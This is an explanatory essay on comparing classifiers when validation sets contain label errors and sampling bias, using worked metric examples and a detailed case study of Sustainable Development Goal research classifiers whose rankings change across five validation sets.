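# Comparing classifiers when every validation set has biases and label errors

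## What a validation set measures

A classifier is a procedure that sorts items into categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and libraries use them to find research papers on a subject. Some classifiers are handwritten rules, such as a long keyword query, and others are statistical models trained on examples. In the simplest case, there is one category, and the classifier either accepts or rejects each item.

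People usually judge a classifier by running it on a validation set, a collection of items that already carry labels and that played no part in its training. They count how often the classifier's output agrees with the labels, and if they have several classifiers to choose from, they prefer the one that agrees most. Scoring on the training items would give too flattering a result. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the reason: a model has already adapted to the observations that trained it. (Many practitioners keep the name "validation set" for the items they use while tuning a model and call the final set a "test set". Both consist of labelled items, and imperfect labels cause the same trouble in both.)

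A validation score estimates how well a classifier will do in use, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate is good if the validation items are correctly labeled and resemble the items the classifier will be used on. In practice, neither condition holds exactly.

### From labels to scores

Suppose a validation set contains 100 research papers, 20 of them labelled as being about clean energy. A classifier accepts 24 papers, and 16 of those carry the label. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes:

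| | Labelled as member | Labelled as non-member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
| Rejected | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

All the common scores come from these four cells.

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that agree with the labels: (16 + 72) / 100 = 88%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of members that the classifier accepts: 16 / 20 = 80%.
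- Specificity is the share of non-members that it rejects: 72 / 80 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of accepted items that are members: 16 / 24 = 66.7%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.667 × 0.80 / (0.667 + 0.80) = 72.7%.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure when members are rare. A classifier that rejected every paper here would still reach 80% accuracy, with a sensitivity of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it lies closer to the lower of the two, and a classifier cannot get a high F1 by accepting everything or by accepting only the one paper it ranks highest. The 72 true negatives do not affect F1. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of items that belong to the category, as well as on the classifier.

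### Averaging over several categories

When a classifier handles more than one category, its results can be combined by macro-averaging or micro-averaging. Macro-averaging computes the F1 score for each category and takes the plain mean. Micro-averaging adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all categories and computes one F1 score from the totals. *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019), a survey, describes the macro-average as a per-category average and the micro-average as a per-document average.

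The choice can determine which classifier scores higher. In this invented example, 100 papers belong to a "health" category and 10 to an "oceans" category, and a paper may belong to both or neither.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Health: true positives / false positives / false negatives | 90 / 10 / 10 | 84 / 16 / 16 |
| Health: F1 | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Oceans: true positives / false positives / false negatives | 4 / 2 / 6 | 8 / 2 / 2 |
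| Oceans: F1 | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Micro-averaged F1 | 87.0% | 83.6% |

Classifier A misses most of the ocean papers, but there are so few of them that these misses barely change the pooled counts. How much this matters depends on whether the user wants the fewest mistakes overall or decent results in every category.

The choice of metric can also affect who wins a real competition. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) re-examines a 2017 competition in which 37 systems classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked the systems by macro-averaged recall, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. The fifth-place system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, at 66.4%, compared with 65.1% and 65.8% for the winners. Its recall also varied less across the three classes, ranging from 64.0% to 69.8%, while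 one winner's ranged from 51.4% to 87.8%. Opitz also read 42 overview papers from similar competitions and found that 73.8% of them gave no argument for their choice of metric, or only a stock phrase.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that two different formulas are called macro F1. One is the formula above. The other averages precision and recall over the categories, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For classifier A, the second formula gives 71.0% instead of 70.0%, but the two results can differ by as much as 50 points.

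### The category, the ground truth and the label

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Machine-learning papers often encourage this assumption by calling the labels "the ground truth", a phrase that conflates three separate things.

Testing a classifier against a validation set involves a category definition, a ground truth for each paper, and a reference label. The definition determines which papers belong in the category. For example, "about clean energy" might mean that a paper mentions renewable power, or that its findings could help someone supply it, and different papers fit each definition. The ground truth is the correct answer for a particular paper under whichever definition applies. The reference label is the answer that the validation set records. It can be wrong because the person who assigned it made a mistake. It can also be correct under a definition that is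 of no use to the person choosing a classifier, and checking labels against that definition won't reveal the problem.

Some items have no single ground truth. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski contrasts guessing the weight of an ox with labelling a sentence. Visitors' guesses at a livestock competition averaged 1,197 lb, which could be checked against the ox's true weight of 1,198 lb. If two people label a sentence "approval" and a third labels it "gratitude", there is no comparable measurement to check their labels against.

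*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as measurement and tries to find out from the data which situation applies. It distinguishes errors caused by a difficult item, by an annotator's stable habits or lack of knowledge, and by passing circumstances such as fatigue. The test data were 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other and written down their reasons. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were.

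When the analysis compared labels with the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, though part of that association is built in because the ambiguity flag came from the pattern of annotations. When it compared labels with what each annotator later endorsed, ambiguous items had slightly lower odds of an error, and nearly all the systematic variation was between annotators. Four annotators are too few to say much about annotators in general. Still, what was associated with label errors depended on whether the analysis assumed one truth for everybody or one for each person, and using a validation set with a single label column means assuming one truth for everybody.

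Reference labels come from several sources:

- Authors label their own papers, or people answer questions about themselves, which is self-assessment.
- Experts in the subject read items and judge them, usually in small numbers because their time is expensive.
- Crowds of non-experts, often paid by the item, supply several labels for each item, and a majority vote settles disagreements.
- Behaviour can serve as a label without anyone making a judgement, as when a search company counts a click on a result as a sign that it was relevant.
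- Models, including other classifiers and large language models, label items cheaply and may share blind spots with the classifiers under test.

### Kinds of label noise

Label noise is the difference between the reference labels and the ground truth. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) categorizes label noise by what the probability of an error depends on.

If errors occur completely at random, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Typing slips are close to this, and Frénay and Kabán cite estimates that encoding errors affect around 5% of entries in real databases. If errors depend on the class, members are mislabelled at a different rate from non-members. For instance, a hurried annotator misses many papers that belong to a category but seldom adds one that does not. If errors depend on the item, borderline or obscure items are mislabelled more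 often than clear ones. At the time, the literature had not established which pattern was most realistic. Chew and colleagues' sentence-pair results suggest that errors depend on the item, at least for that task and under the consensus definition.

Random label errors make even a perfect classifier look worse. If 5% of the labels are wrong, it scores 95%, however many items the set contains. The distortion is greatest for rare categories. In a set with 20 members of a category and 80 non-members, a 5% error rate mislabels on average one member as a non-member and four non-members as members, so about a sixth of the papers labelled as members do not belong.

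*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) measures the effect in a simulation, where the experimenter knows every correct label. The simulated set had 1,000 items, about a fifth of them members of the class, and five labellers of varying reliability who each labelled only some of the items.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the correct labels | 71.2% | 81.0% | 42.1% |
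| Against each labeller alone (range) | 61.8–66.8% | 57.4–66.7% | 40.5–46.5% |
| Su's corrected estimate | 70.0% | 79.5% | 39.7% |

Sensitivity fell the most. Non-members outnumbered members four to one, so the labellers mistakenly put many non-members into the category. The classifier correctly rejected most of these, but each rejection counted as a miss. Precision hardly changed because, among the items the classifier accepted, non-members wrongly labelled as members roughly offset members that the labellers had overlooked.

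Su's correction uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each item is a member, given its labels and the classifier's output, without deciding which labels are correct. The calculation starts from the prevalence and each labeller's error rate. Adding up the probabilities gives expected counts for the four cells of the confusion matrix, and from them a provisional sensitivity and false-positive rate for the classifier. Those two figures go back into Bayes' rule, and the cycle repeats until they stop changing, which took seven rounds in this case. A simpler method, which treats each item's most probable label as correct, came close on accuracy (72.0%) but overstated sensitivity at 86.8%.

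The method requires knowing the prevalence and the labellers' error rates. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the labellers' errors. The simulated classifier met this condition by design because its errors did not depend on item difficulty, but real classifiers and annotators may well make errors on the same ambiguous papers.

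The same paper shows that nine people who each mislabel 25% of items together provide more information about the true labels than one expert who mislabels 5%. A majority vote among the nine would be wrong on about 4.9% of items. These results again require the labellers' errors to be independent. Nine people who misread the instructions in the same way provide little more information than one.

### Sampling error and bias

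A score can also be off because of which items happened to be in the set. If someone drew another 100 papers in the same way, the classifier would get a slightly different score by chance. This is sampling error, usually measured by the standard error. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so it shrinks as the set grows.

Bias is a systematic difference between the score a set gives on average and the quantity the user wants to know. It may come from the choice of items or from the labels, and adding more items of the same sort leaves it where it was. Suppose a classifier will be right 75% of the time in use, but the way a team builds its validation sets yields 80% on average:

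| Items in the set | Standard error | Range of 95% of scores | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72.2–87.8% | 5 points | 6.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 79.2–80.8% | 5 points | 5.0 points |

The total is the root mean square error, √(standard error² + bias²). A hundred times as many labels reduce it by only about a fifth. The range from 10,000 items looks more precise but is more misleading, because it excludes the true value of 75%, which the range from 100 items includes.

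*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws a related distinction. As the news site ExecutiveGov summarizes it, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the questions in the set are only a sample of that population. Neither measure helps if that population is the wrong one.

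Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example of that mistake, with 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. When they divided the segments at random between training and validation, the classifier reached 97.0% accuracy, with little variation between divisions. When they held out all of each person's segments together, accuracy was 71.0%. The random division let the classifier recognise people from the training data. For diagnosing new patients, the dataset provides only 30 independent cases, however many segments it contains.

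Comparing many classifiers on one validation set can turn sampling error into bias. Baygin and colleagues consider 50 candidates that each have a true accuracy of 86% and are scored on the same 200 items. The standard error of each score is about 2.5 points. If the scores vary independently, the expected top score is 91.2%, and reporting it as the winner's accuracy overstates that accuracy by about five points, even if every label is correct.

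## Why one validation set may not settle which classifier is best

An inflated score does little harm to somebody who only wants to choose the best classifier, provided the best one still comes first. The case for doubting that it will has four premises:

1. A validation score measures agreement with the reference labels of the items in the set.
2. Those items and labels depend on how somebody chose the items, who labelled them and how the labellers understood the category.
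3. The resulting errors suit some classifiers better than others.
4. No outside standard shows which set is right.

If all four hold, two carefully made validation sets can rank the same classifiers differently, and the scores alone won't show which ranking to trust. Someone with only one set would never notice, because they would have no second ranking to compare.

The first two premises follow from what a validation set is. The third is easier to doubt, because errors change the order of the classifiers only if they affect some classifiers' scores more than others. If they lowered every score by five points, all the scores would be wrong but the order would still be right. Suppose, however, that a set contains only papers whose abstracts use the word "sustainable". A keyword query for that word will score very well, and a classifier that can also recognise relevant papers without the word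 will not score any higher for it.

### Ten classifiers on five sets

The Sustainable Development Goals are 17 aims that United Nations members adopted in 2015, including ending poverty (goal 1), good health (goal 3) and climate action (goal 13). Universities want to know how much of their research supports each goal, and Times Higher Education uses a classifier from the publisher Elsevier to help rank them by this measure.

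Kashnitsky, Roberge and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Approaches to Identifying Research Supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals*, scored ten such classifiers, adding newer ones in revisions up to December 2023. Five are long keyword queries, including those of the University of Auckland and of Aurora, an alliance of European universities. Two are machine-learning models. The three latest Elsevier versions combine queries with a model that adds about 3.5% more papers. The five validation sets came from quite different sources:

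| Set | Size | Who labelled it | Stated flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora survey | 6,741 papers | 244 senior researchers, each judging papers for a goal they knew | Researchers came from Western European universities |
| Aurora suggestions | 3,964 papers | Researchers in the same survey, naming papers they thought relevant | They vouched for their own expertise and may have wanted to cite their own work |
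| Elsevier multi-label | 6,000 papers, 30% of them matching no goal | Three experts per paper | Annotators knew the goals less well than the analysts behind Elsevier's queries |
| Chile | About 1,200 papers | Researchers at the Pontificia Universidad Católica, assessing their own papers | Self-assessment; only Chilean researchers |
| OSDG | 32,431 text excerpts | About 1,000 citizen scientists from over 110 countries | Volunteers not versed in the goals |

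For the OSDG set, the comparison used only the 26,217 excerpts on which the votes for and against a goal differed by at least two. These are the F1 scores, in percent, with the micro-average first and the macro-average second:

| Classifier | Aurora survey | Aurora suggestions | Elsevier | Chile | OSDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland queries | 49 / 40 | 46 / 33 | 69 / 62 | 60 / 37 | 47 / 40 |
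| Aurora model | 53 / 44 | 39 / 32 | 64 / 57 | 55 / 38 | 53 / 46 |
| Aurora queries, version 5 | 55 / 42 | 15 / 18 | 37 / 38 | 12 / 14 | 26 / 20 |
| Elsevier 2020 | 47 / 35 | 46 / 28 | 63 / 47 | 55 / 25 | 33 / 27 |
| Elsevier 2021 and 2022 | 46 / 39 | 38 / 32 | 73 / 67 | 46 / 34 | 41 / 35 |
| Elsevier 2023 | 45 / 38 | 37 / 30 | 72 / 66 | 46 / 31 | 42 / 36 |
| South African model | 51 / 40 | 45 / 35 | 72 / 60 | 65 / 41 | not scored |
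| SIRIS queries | 36 / 33 | 29 / 25 | 49 / 45 | 37 / 30 | 37 / 37 |
| Bordignon queries | 45 / 34 | 50 / 30 | 60 / 48 | 61 / 32 | not scored |

A different classifier scores highest by micro-average on each validation set. Aurora's queries lead on Aurora's survey, and Elsevier's 2021 method, along with its near-identical 2022 version, leads on Elsevier's set. The Bordignon queries lead on the suggested papers, the South African model on the Chilean papers, and Aurora's machine-learning model on the OSDG excerpts.

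Some of these leads are small. The South African model is one point behind Elsevier's on Elsevier's own set, and the table has no margins of error, so that lead could be chance. Chance could not explain the results for Aurora's queries. They come first on the Aurora survey, so a university that had only that survey would have chosen them, but they come last on each of the other four sets, where Elsevier's 2021 method beats them by 15 to 36 points.

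Whether Elsevier's own classifier improved between 2020 and 2021 depends on the validation set and on how F1 is averaged. Its micro-averaged F1 rose by ten points on Elsevier's set and eight on OSDG, but fell by eight on the suggested papers, nine on the Chilean papers and one on the Aurora survey. Micro-averages depend heavily on goal 3, because health papers are so numerous. The macro-average rose on all five sets, so the update seems to have helped with the less common goals whichever set one uses.

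Precision varied just as widely depending on who judged the results. Elsevier's analysts accepted a query only if at least 90% of a random sample of its results fitted their criteria. The 2021 method had a precision of 69% on the multi-label set and 44% on the Aurora survey.

### Why Aurora's queries fell so far

The Aurora survey and the Aurora suggestions come from the same exercise, yet the queries scored 55 on one and 15 on the other. The researchers picked out the relevant papers from a random sample of 100 that Aurora's queries had found, and they also named further papers that belonged to the goal.

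According to *Evaluation on Accuracy of Mapping Science* (Schmidt and Vanderfeesten, 2021), the papers in the survey came from version 4 of the queries, whereas the F1 scores are for version 5, which Aurora's team revised after seeing the survey responses. The two versions share only 42% of the papers that either one finds, so the queries did not do well on the first task simply because they were tested on their own output.

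Version 5 still had an advantage, because a closely related classifier had already filtered the papers and version 5's developers had seen the researchers' answers. Version 4 would have found every accepted paper because of how the set was built. By Schmidt and Vanderfeesten's counts, version 5 found 3,889 of the 6,740 accepted papers (58%), but only 305 of the 4,106 papers that researchers suggested themselves (7.4%). Much of the shortfall was in health (goal 3), where it found 23 of the 1,255 suggested papers. For climate action, it found 55 of 94.

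The filter only partly explains the low recall. Aurora's team wrote the queries to return few irrelevant papers, even if that meant missing many relevant ones, and those misses show up when the queries are tested on a list of supposedly relevant papers. Recall was also low on the Elsevier set (26%), the OSDG set (17%) and the Chilean set (7%). Some of the suggested papers may also have had little to do with the goal, because the researchers had an incentive to promote their own work.

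On the survey itself, the queries ranked first because of their precision, which was 65%, while no other classifier exceeded 52%. Their recall was 47%, the second lowest of the ten. The way the set records labels may have helped the queries. The set contains 6,741 papers, almost exactly the number accepted (6,740), so it seems to include only relevant papers, although its description says that it also includes the suggestions. Each researcher had judged papers for one goal. If the set has no other labels, a classifier loses precision when it assigns a paper to a goal for which nobody judged it, even if the paper belongs there.

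Missing labels would penalise classifiers that tend to assign several goals to a paper. The SIRIS queries had a recall of 62% on the survey but a precision of 25%. Version 5 of Aurora's queries assigns only one goal to 84% of the papers it labels, so missing labels would penalise it less than SIRIS.

Kashnitsky and colleagues' paper defines precision as the number of correct assignments divided by the number of papers "tagged with the same SDG ID in the given validation set". Read literally, that is recall. The wording is probably a slip, because precision and recall differ in the tables and together reproduce the F1 scores (69% and 78% give 73%). More importantly, the scoring ignored all predictions outside the validation sets, so a query could return many false matches in the rest of the literature without lowering its score.

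Several authors also built the systems they compared. Nine of the fifteen worked for Elsevier, three worked at Auckland, and two others had developed Aurora's machine-learning model. Having rivals on the same paper is some protection against favouritism, and the paper names no overall winner. However, it calls Elsevier's queries "slightly more stable" across the sets, which the F1 table hardly supports. The micro-average of Elsevier's 2021 method varies by 35 points, compared with 23 for Auckland's queries.

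### Cautious and liberal systems

A second comparison, *Using novel data and ensemble models to improve automated labeling* (Wulff, Meier and Mata, 2023), found a more general reason for the changes in ranking. It started with seven systems, none built by its authors, and tested them on three labelled sets. Four of the systems were versions of the Aurora, Elsevier, Auckland and SIRIS queries. Two others, SDGO and SDSN, are simple keyword lists that assign a goal if a single keyword appears. The seventh, OSDG, relies on machine learning.

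(The abstract of that preprint swaps the definitions of sensitivity and specificity, while its results section has them right. In the journal version, Wulff, Meier and Mata (2024) corrected the abstract but left the same slip in the discussion.)

Two of the sets overlap with those above. One has 10,682 paper titles from the Aurora survey, including titles of papers that researchers rejected, and the other has 37,575 OSDG excerpts. For both, Wulff and colleagues counted only the goal that the labellers had been asked about, which they accepted for 63% of the titles and 82% of the excerpts. The third set has 9,172 news articles about the goals. The experts who wrote them labelled each article for all 17 goals. Every article supports at least one goal, but most of its 17 labels are "no".

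The systems differed mainly in how readily they assigned a goal. Cautious systems such as Elsevier's did best on the news articles, where most labels are negative, while liberal ones did best on the titles and excerpts, where most are positive. Elsevier's queries reached 82% accuracy on the news articles, and SDSN reached 69% on the titles and excerpts.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks because a system that accepted every suggested goal would be right on 63% of the titles and 82% of the excerpts, or about 73% on average. Sets with so few negative examples favor classifiers that accept most goals, and they can't show how often a classifier would wrongly accept a goal in ordinary use.

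The two comparisons even produced different results on the Aurora survey. Aurora's queries, which are among the most cautious, led on this survey in Kashnitsky and colleagues' table, but liberal systems did better when Wulff and colleagues used the same researchers' judgements. Wulff and colleagues put the rejected papers back in, ignored goals that nobody had judged, gave the systems only titles, and tested a partly different group of systems. So one labelling exercise can yield two validation sets that favour opposite kinds of classifier.

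To look for false positives, Wulff and colleagues ran the systems on texts that should have nothing to do with the goals: 82,245 cooking recipes, 42,656 reviews of Disneyland and 860 mathematics lectures. A few recipes or reviews may really touch on a goal, but they also generated documents of random words, where any goal found is a false positive. Every system found goals in every kind of text, and found more in longer texts. In random documents of 10,000 words, OSDG found 1.7 goals on average and SDSN found 9.0. SDSN was the strongest system on the titles and excerpts but the worst on these documents. Aurora and Elsevier had low false-positive rates overall.

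Wulff and colleagues then trained a combined model. For each goal, it takes the yes-or-no answers of the six keyword systems and the length of the text, and it learns from the three labelled sets and from random text how to weigh them. Tested on items held out of its training, it did about as well as the best system on each kind of set:

| | News: accuracy | News: F1 | Titles and excerpts: accuracy | Titles and excerpts: F1 |
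|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single system | 82% (Elsevier) | 46% | 69% (SDSN) | 73% |
| Combined model | 83% | 54% | 69% | 71% |

They call it the best choice for the uses they considered, which is fair, but the held-out items came from the same three sets as the training items. Adding text length improved the model considerably, but length also nearly identifies which set a text belongs to, since titles average 18 words, excerpts 95 and news articles 674. The model may have learned to give positive labels more readily to short texts than to long ones because of how these three sets happen to be labelled. Length is also a legitimate clue, since long texts do produce more false matches. Measuring how much of the gain carries over to other data would require a fourth set.

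### The missing outside standard

Nobody has a correct list of the papers that support each goal, which would make the disagreement between validation sets easy to resolve. The classifiers' results differ too much to serve as one. Li, Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Comparison of Sustainable Development Goals Labeling Systems based on Topic Coverage*, ran six keyword systems on the same 1.85 million papers from 2019. Aurora's queries assigned at least one goal to 6.0% of them, Elsevier's to 22.4%, Auckland's to 41.8% and SDGO's to 87.3%.

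Turunen and Sandgren (2025), in *Comparing the SDG-classification systems of Dimensions, InCites and SciVal*, argue that nobody can establish which scheme is best without shared external standards. For the same reason, they add, even perfect agreement among the schemes would not prove them correct.

This is persuasive for contested papers, but some assignments can still be shown to be wrong. Li and colleagues found that Auckland's queries had assigned 3,330 papers on noncoding RNA to goal 10, reduced inequalities, because the keyword "migration" matched papers about the spread of cancer cells. No sensible definition of the goal includes those papers. A validation set can therefore expose clear errors even if nobody has settled the borderline cases. The fourth premise holds for the borderline cases, which matter most when the competing classifiers no longer make clear errors.

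### Rankings that survive a change of set

The best-known evidence against this argument comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new validation sets for two standard collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. Each percentage point of improvement on the old sets corresponded to more than one point on the new ones.

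*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to error rates on other image collections but a reasonable guide to rankings, since models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on those collections.

*YourBench* (2025), a newer replication with language models, gives a more mixed result. It compares eight models' scores on seven subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with their scores on new questions for the same subjects. The new questions were harder, but the models ranked in the same order by average score. Across the 56 pairs of model and subject, however, the rank correlation between old and new scores was only 0.30. Either test would have led to the same choice of model for general use, but the choice for a single subject might have depended on the test.

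Rankings are also more fragile when scores are close. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examines questions that favour particular families of language models. The analysis splits the models into two halves with different owners and uses each half to identify the fifth of the questions that most favour particular families. The two lists overlapped by 31.5% to 38.5%, where chance would give 20%, so this favouring is partly a stable property of the questions. It need not alter a ranking, however, since on one benchmark, WinoGrande, the pattern recurred without an unusual number of reversals among near-tied models.

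These results show that the third premise doesn't always hold, but they don't make the Sustainable Development Goal rankings reliable. Repeating the original procedure tests whether a ranking depended on the particular pictures, but it also repeats any bias the procedure had. The five sets in Kashnitsky and colleagues' comparison came from different procedures, and the classifiers had different aims, with Aurora's queries built for precision and Elsevier's for wide coverage. Those differences make reversals much more likely than among image classifiers that all try to name the same objects.

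Some orderings hold on every set there too. Auckland's queries beat the SIRIS queries on all five sets by either average. If F1 is the right measure, a user could drop SIRIS from the shortlist with some confidence and still not know which classifier is best.

### A flawed set for a stated purpose

A flawed validation set can still be useful. A list containing only relevant papers can measure a classifier's recall, but not how well it rejects irrelevant papers. Elsevier used a noisy collection of 465,000 papers from specialised journals this way, reporting recall but not precision. Likewise, a Chilean university that wants to reproduce its own researchers' view of their work has good reason to prefer the Chilean set, even though that set relies on self-assessment.

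Wulff and colleagues similarly argue that a liberal classifier suits a collection in which most texts are probably relevant, such as the mission statements of charities. A cautious one is better when false matches are a serious problem.

One validation set may settle which classifier is best for a particular purpose, if its items and labels fit that purpose and the best classifier's lead is large enough. The purpose has to be chosen first because different classifiers can lead on different measures, even on the same set. On Elsevier's multi-label set, for example, the 2021 method has the highest F1 (73%), the South African model the highest precision (74%) and Auckland's queries the highest recall (85%).

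### Errors or different definitions

Perhaps the validation sets disagree because their makers interpreted the goals differently, and most of the labels are correct under their makers' interpretations. Kashnitsky and colleagues favour this explanation for why the Elsevier and Aurora classifiers each did best on their own project's validation set, since each project built its classifier and validation set around its own interpretation.

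The definitions differ. For its main poverty query, Elsevier's team required papers to mention alleviating poverty or something similar, not just poverty. In a small test on German titles, the person classifying by hand excluded teacher training in Germany from goal 4, quality education, because the official indicators cover teacher training only in the Global South. Turunen and Sandgren compared how three databases label the University of Helsinki's publications. For gender equality, only 5% of the papers InCites assigned to the goal were also in SciVal's list. The main reason seemed to be that InCites included a lot of medical research, while SciVal and Dimensions concentrated on the social sciences.

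If validation sets rank classifiers differently because they use different definitions, correcting labels will not make the rankings agree. A user has to decide which definition to adopt before asking which classifier is best, and one good set that uses that definition might then be enough.

A recent study suggests that settling the definition first would help only in part, because annotators who shared written guidelines still disagreed about many papers. In *AlmaSDG*, Bolognini, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) spent a year with sustainability experts writing guidelines on what counts as a contribution to each goal and using them to label papers. The guidelines accept direct contributions, such as developing a technology, and indirect ones, such as reviewing the state of the art, but exclude passing mentions. Pairs of annotators labelled 139 papers for all 17 goals. Their average agreement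 was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.86 for gender equality but only 0.23 for decent work and economic growth. The annotators resolved their differences by discussion.

The scores on this set also show how a definition can favour a classifier. The language model GPT came first with a macro-averaged F1 of 68%, ahead of Gemini at 63%. The best Elsevier configuration reached 54%, and an Aurora classifier came last with 35%. Bolognini and colleagues gave the language models a prompt based on the annotators' guidelines, whereas the older tools used their developers' built-in definitions. GPT may well be the better classifier, but its lead over the older tools may partly reflect that prompt.

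Both explanations therefore have some support, but we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributes. To find out, several people would need to label the same collection of papers independently under each definition. Disagreement among people using the same definition would indicate error or ambiguity, and any further disagreement between the definitions would reflect a real difference in meaning.

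## Sampling bias: how items enter the set

Two validation sets can rank classifiers differently even if both use the same definition and every label is correct, because they may contain different kinds of items. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the items in a validation set and the items a classifier will be used on. It is separate from label noise, which is error in the recorded labels, so a team that rechecks and corrects every label will still have the same sampling bias.

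Sampling bias distorts scores when the validation set has too many items of a kind on which a classifier does unusually well or badly. A set containing only papers whose first author has a surname from A to M is also unrepresentative, but probably no classifier does better or worse on it.

### The share of members

Relevant papers are rare in most collections, so a team that labelled a random sample would spend most of its time on irrelevant ones. To avoid this, a team may build a set that is about half members. Sensitivity depends only on the members and specificity only on the non-members, so a change in their proportions leaves both as they were. Precision does change:

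precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Among 10,000 papers of which half are members, a liberal classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity accepts 4,500 members and 250 non-members, so its precision is about 95%. If only 2% are members, it accepts 180 members and 490 non-members, and its precision falls to 27%, while its accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.9%. The table compares it with a cautious classifier that has 60% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity.

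| Prevalence | Liberal: precision | Liberal: F1 | Cautious: precision | Cautious: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 99.2% | 74.8% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 76.6% | 93.0% | 72.9% |
| 2% | 26.9% | 41.4% | 71.0% | 65.0% |

The liberal classifier leads by 18 points on the balanced set and trails by 24 points at 2% prevalence. The ranking reverses at about 8%. Wulff and colleagues found the same pattern among real systems.

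A team that knows the prevalence in use can put it into the formula to calculate the expected precision. It can also record how many items it sampled from. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes the medical version of this method. Researchers start with a group of patients suspected of having a disease, compare those who turn out to have it with a sample of those who do not, and use the known size of the whole group to restore the true proportions. For patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, estimates from such samples, averaged over 100 simulations, were close to those from the full group.

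Both corrections adjust only the proportions. They assume that the members in the set resemble the members in use, and likewise for the non-members.

### The choice of non-members

The non-members of a category are everything else in the world, so a validation set can hold only a small selection of them. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros tested how much that selection matters in six image datasets. They trained a detector on each dataset and scored it twice on the same members, first against the dataset's own non-members and then against an equal number of non-members taken from all six datasets.

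For cars, the detectors' average precision (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) fell from 67.6% to 53.8% on SUN09, from 62.4% to 51.3% on LabelMe and from 56.3% to 47.1% on PASCAL. On ImageNet it rose from 60.5% to 65.2%. Torralba and Efros think that ImageNet's own non-members were already varied enough, and that scores on two other datasets changed little because their images were too easy.

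Photographs of boats nearly always show water, so a validation set for a boat detector needs some photographs of rivers and lakes without boats. Otherwise, a classifier that has only learned to recognise water can score well. Similarly, a validation set for finding research papers on the goal of reduced inequalities needs some cancer papers that mention cell migration, to test whether a classifier is relying on the word "migration".

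A team can look for such difficult non-members by running standard algorithms on a large unlabelled collection, keeping what they accept and removing the true members by hand. But Torralba and Efros point out that this biases the set against those algorithms. A new classifier with different weaknesses will look better than it should, because nobody collected the items it gets wrong.

### Clear cases

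A set can also leave out borderline items. Suppose one classifier accepts 98% of clear members and 60% of borderline ones, while a second accepts 92% and 80%. On a set containing only clear members, the first has the higher sensitivity. If half the members encountered in actual use are borderline, the first finds 79% of all members and the second finds 86%.

Teams often deliberately remove borderline items because their labels are the least certain. The comparison of ten Sustainable Development Goal classifiers excluded the OSDG excerpts on which the volunteers' votes were close. This was reasonable, since those excerpts may have had no clear ground truth, but the resulting scores do not measure how well the classifiers handle disputed text.

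A medical test's measured accuracy can change with the mix of people in the study. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this spectrum effect in 1978, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how it arises in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are defined by a threshold on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar for diabetes, and tests measure where people fall on that scale with some error. People near the threshold are most likely to get the wrong result, so a test looks better in a study with few of them. Two simulated populations, each with a disease prevalence of 20%, show the difference. Sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% when people's values formed a single bell curve, but 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

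Their hypothetical case shows why adjusting for prevalence may not be enough. A doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. The first report compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. It found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each, which imply a precision of 78% at 10% prevalence. A second report, from the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which imply a precision of 50% at the same prevalence. A doctor who relied on the first report would be far too confident in a positive result, even after using the right prevalence.

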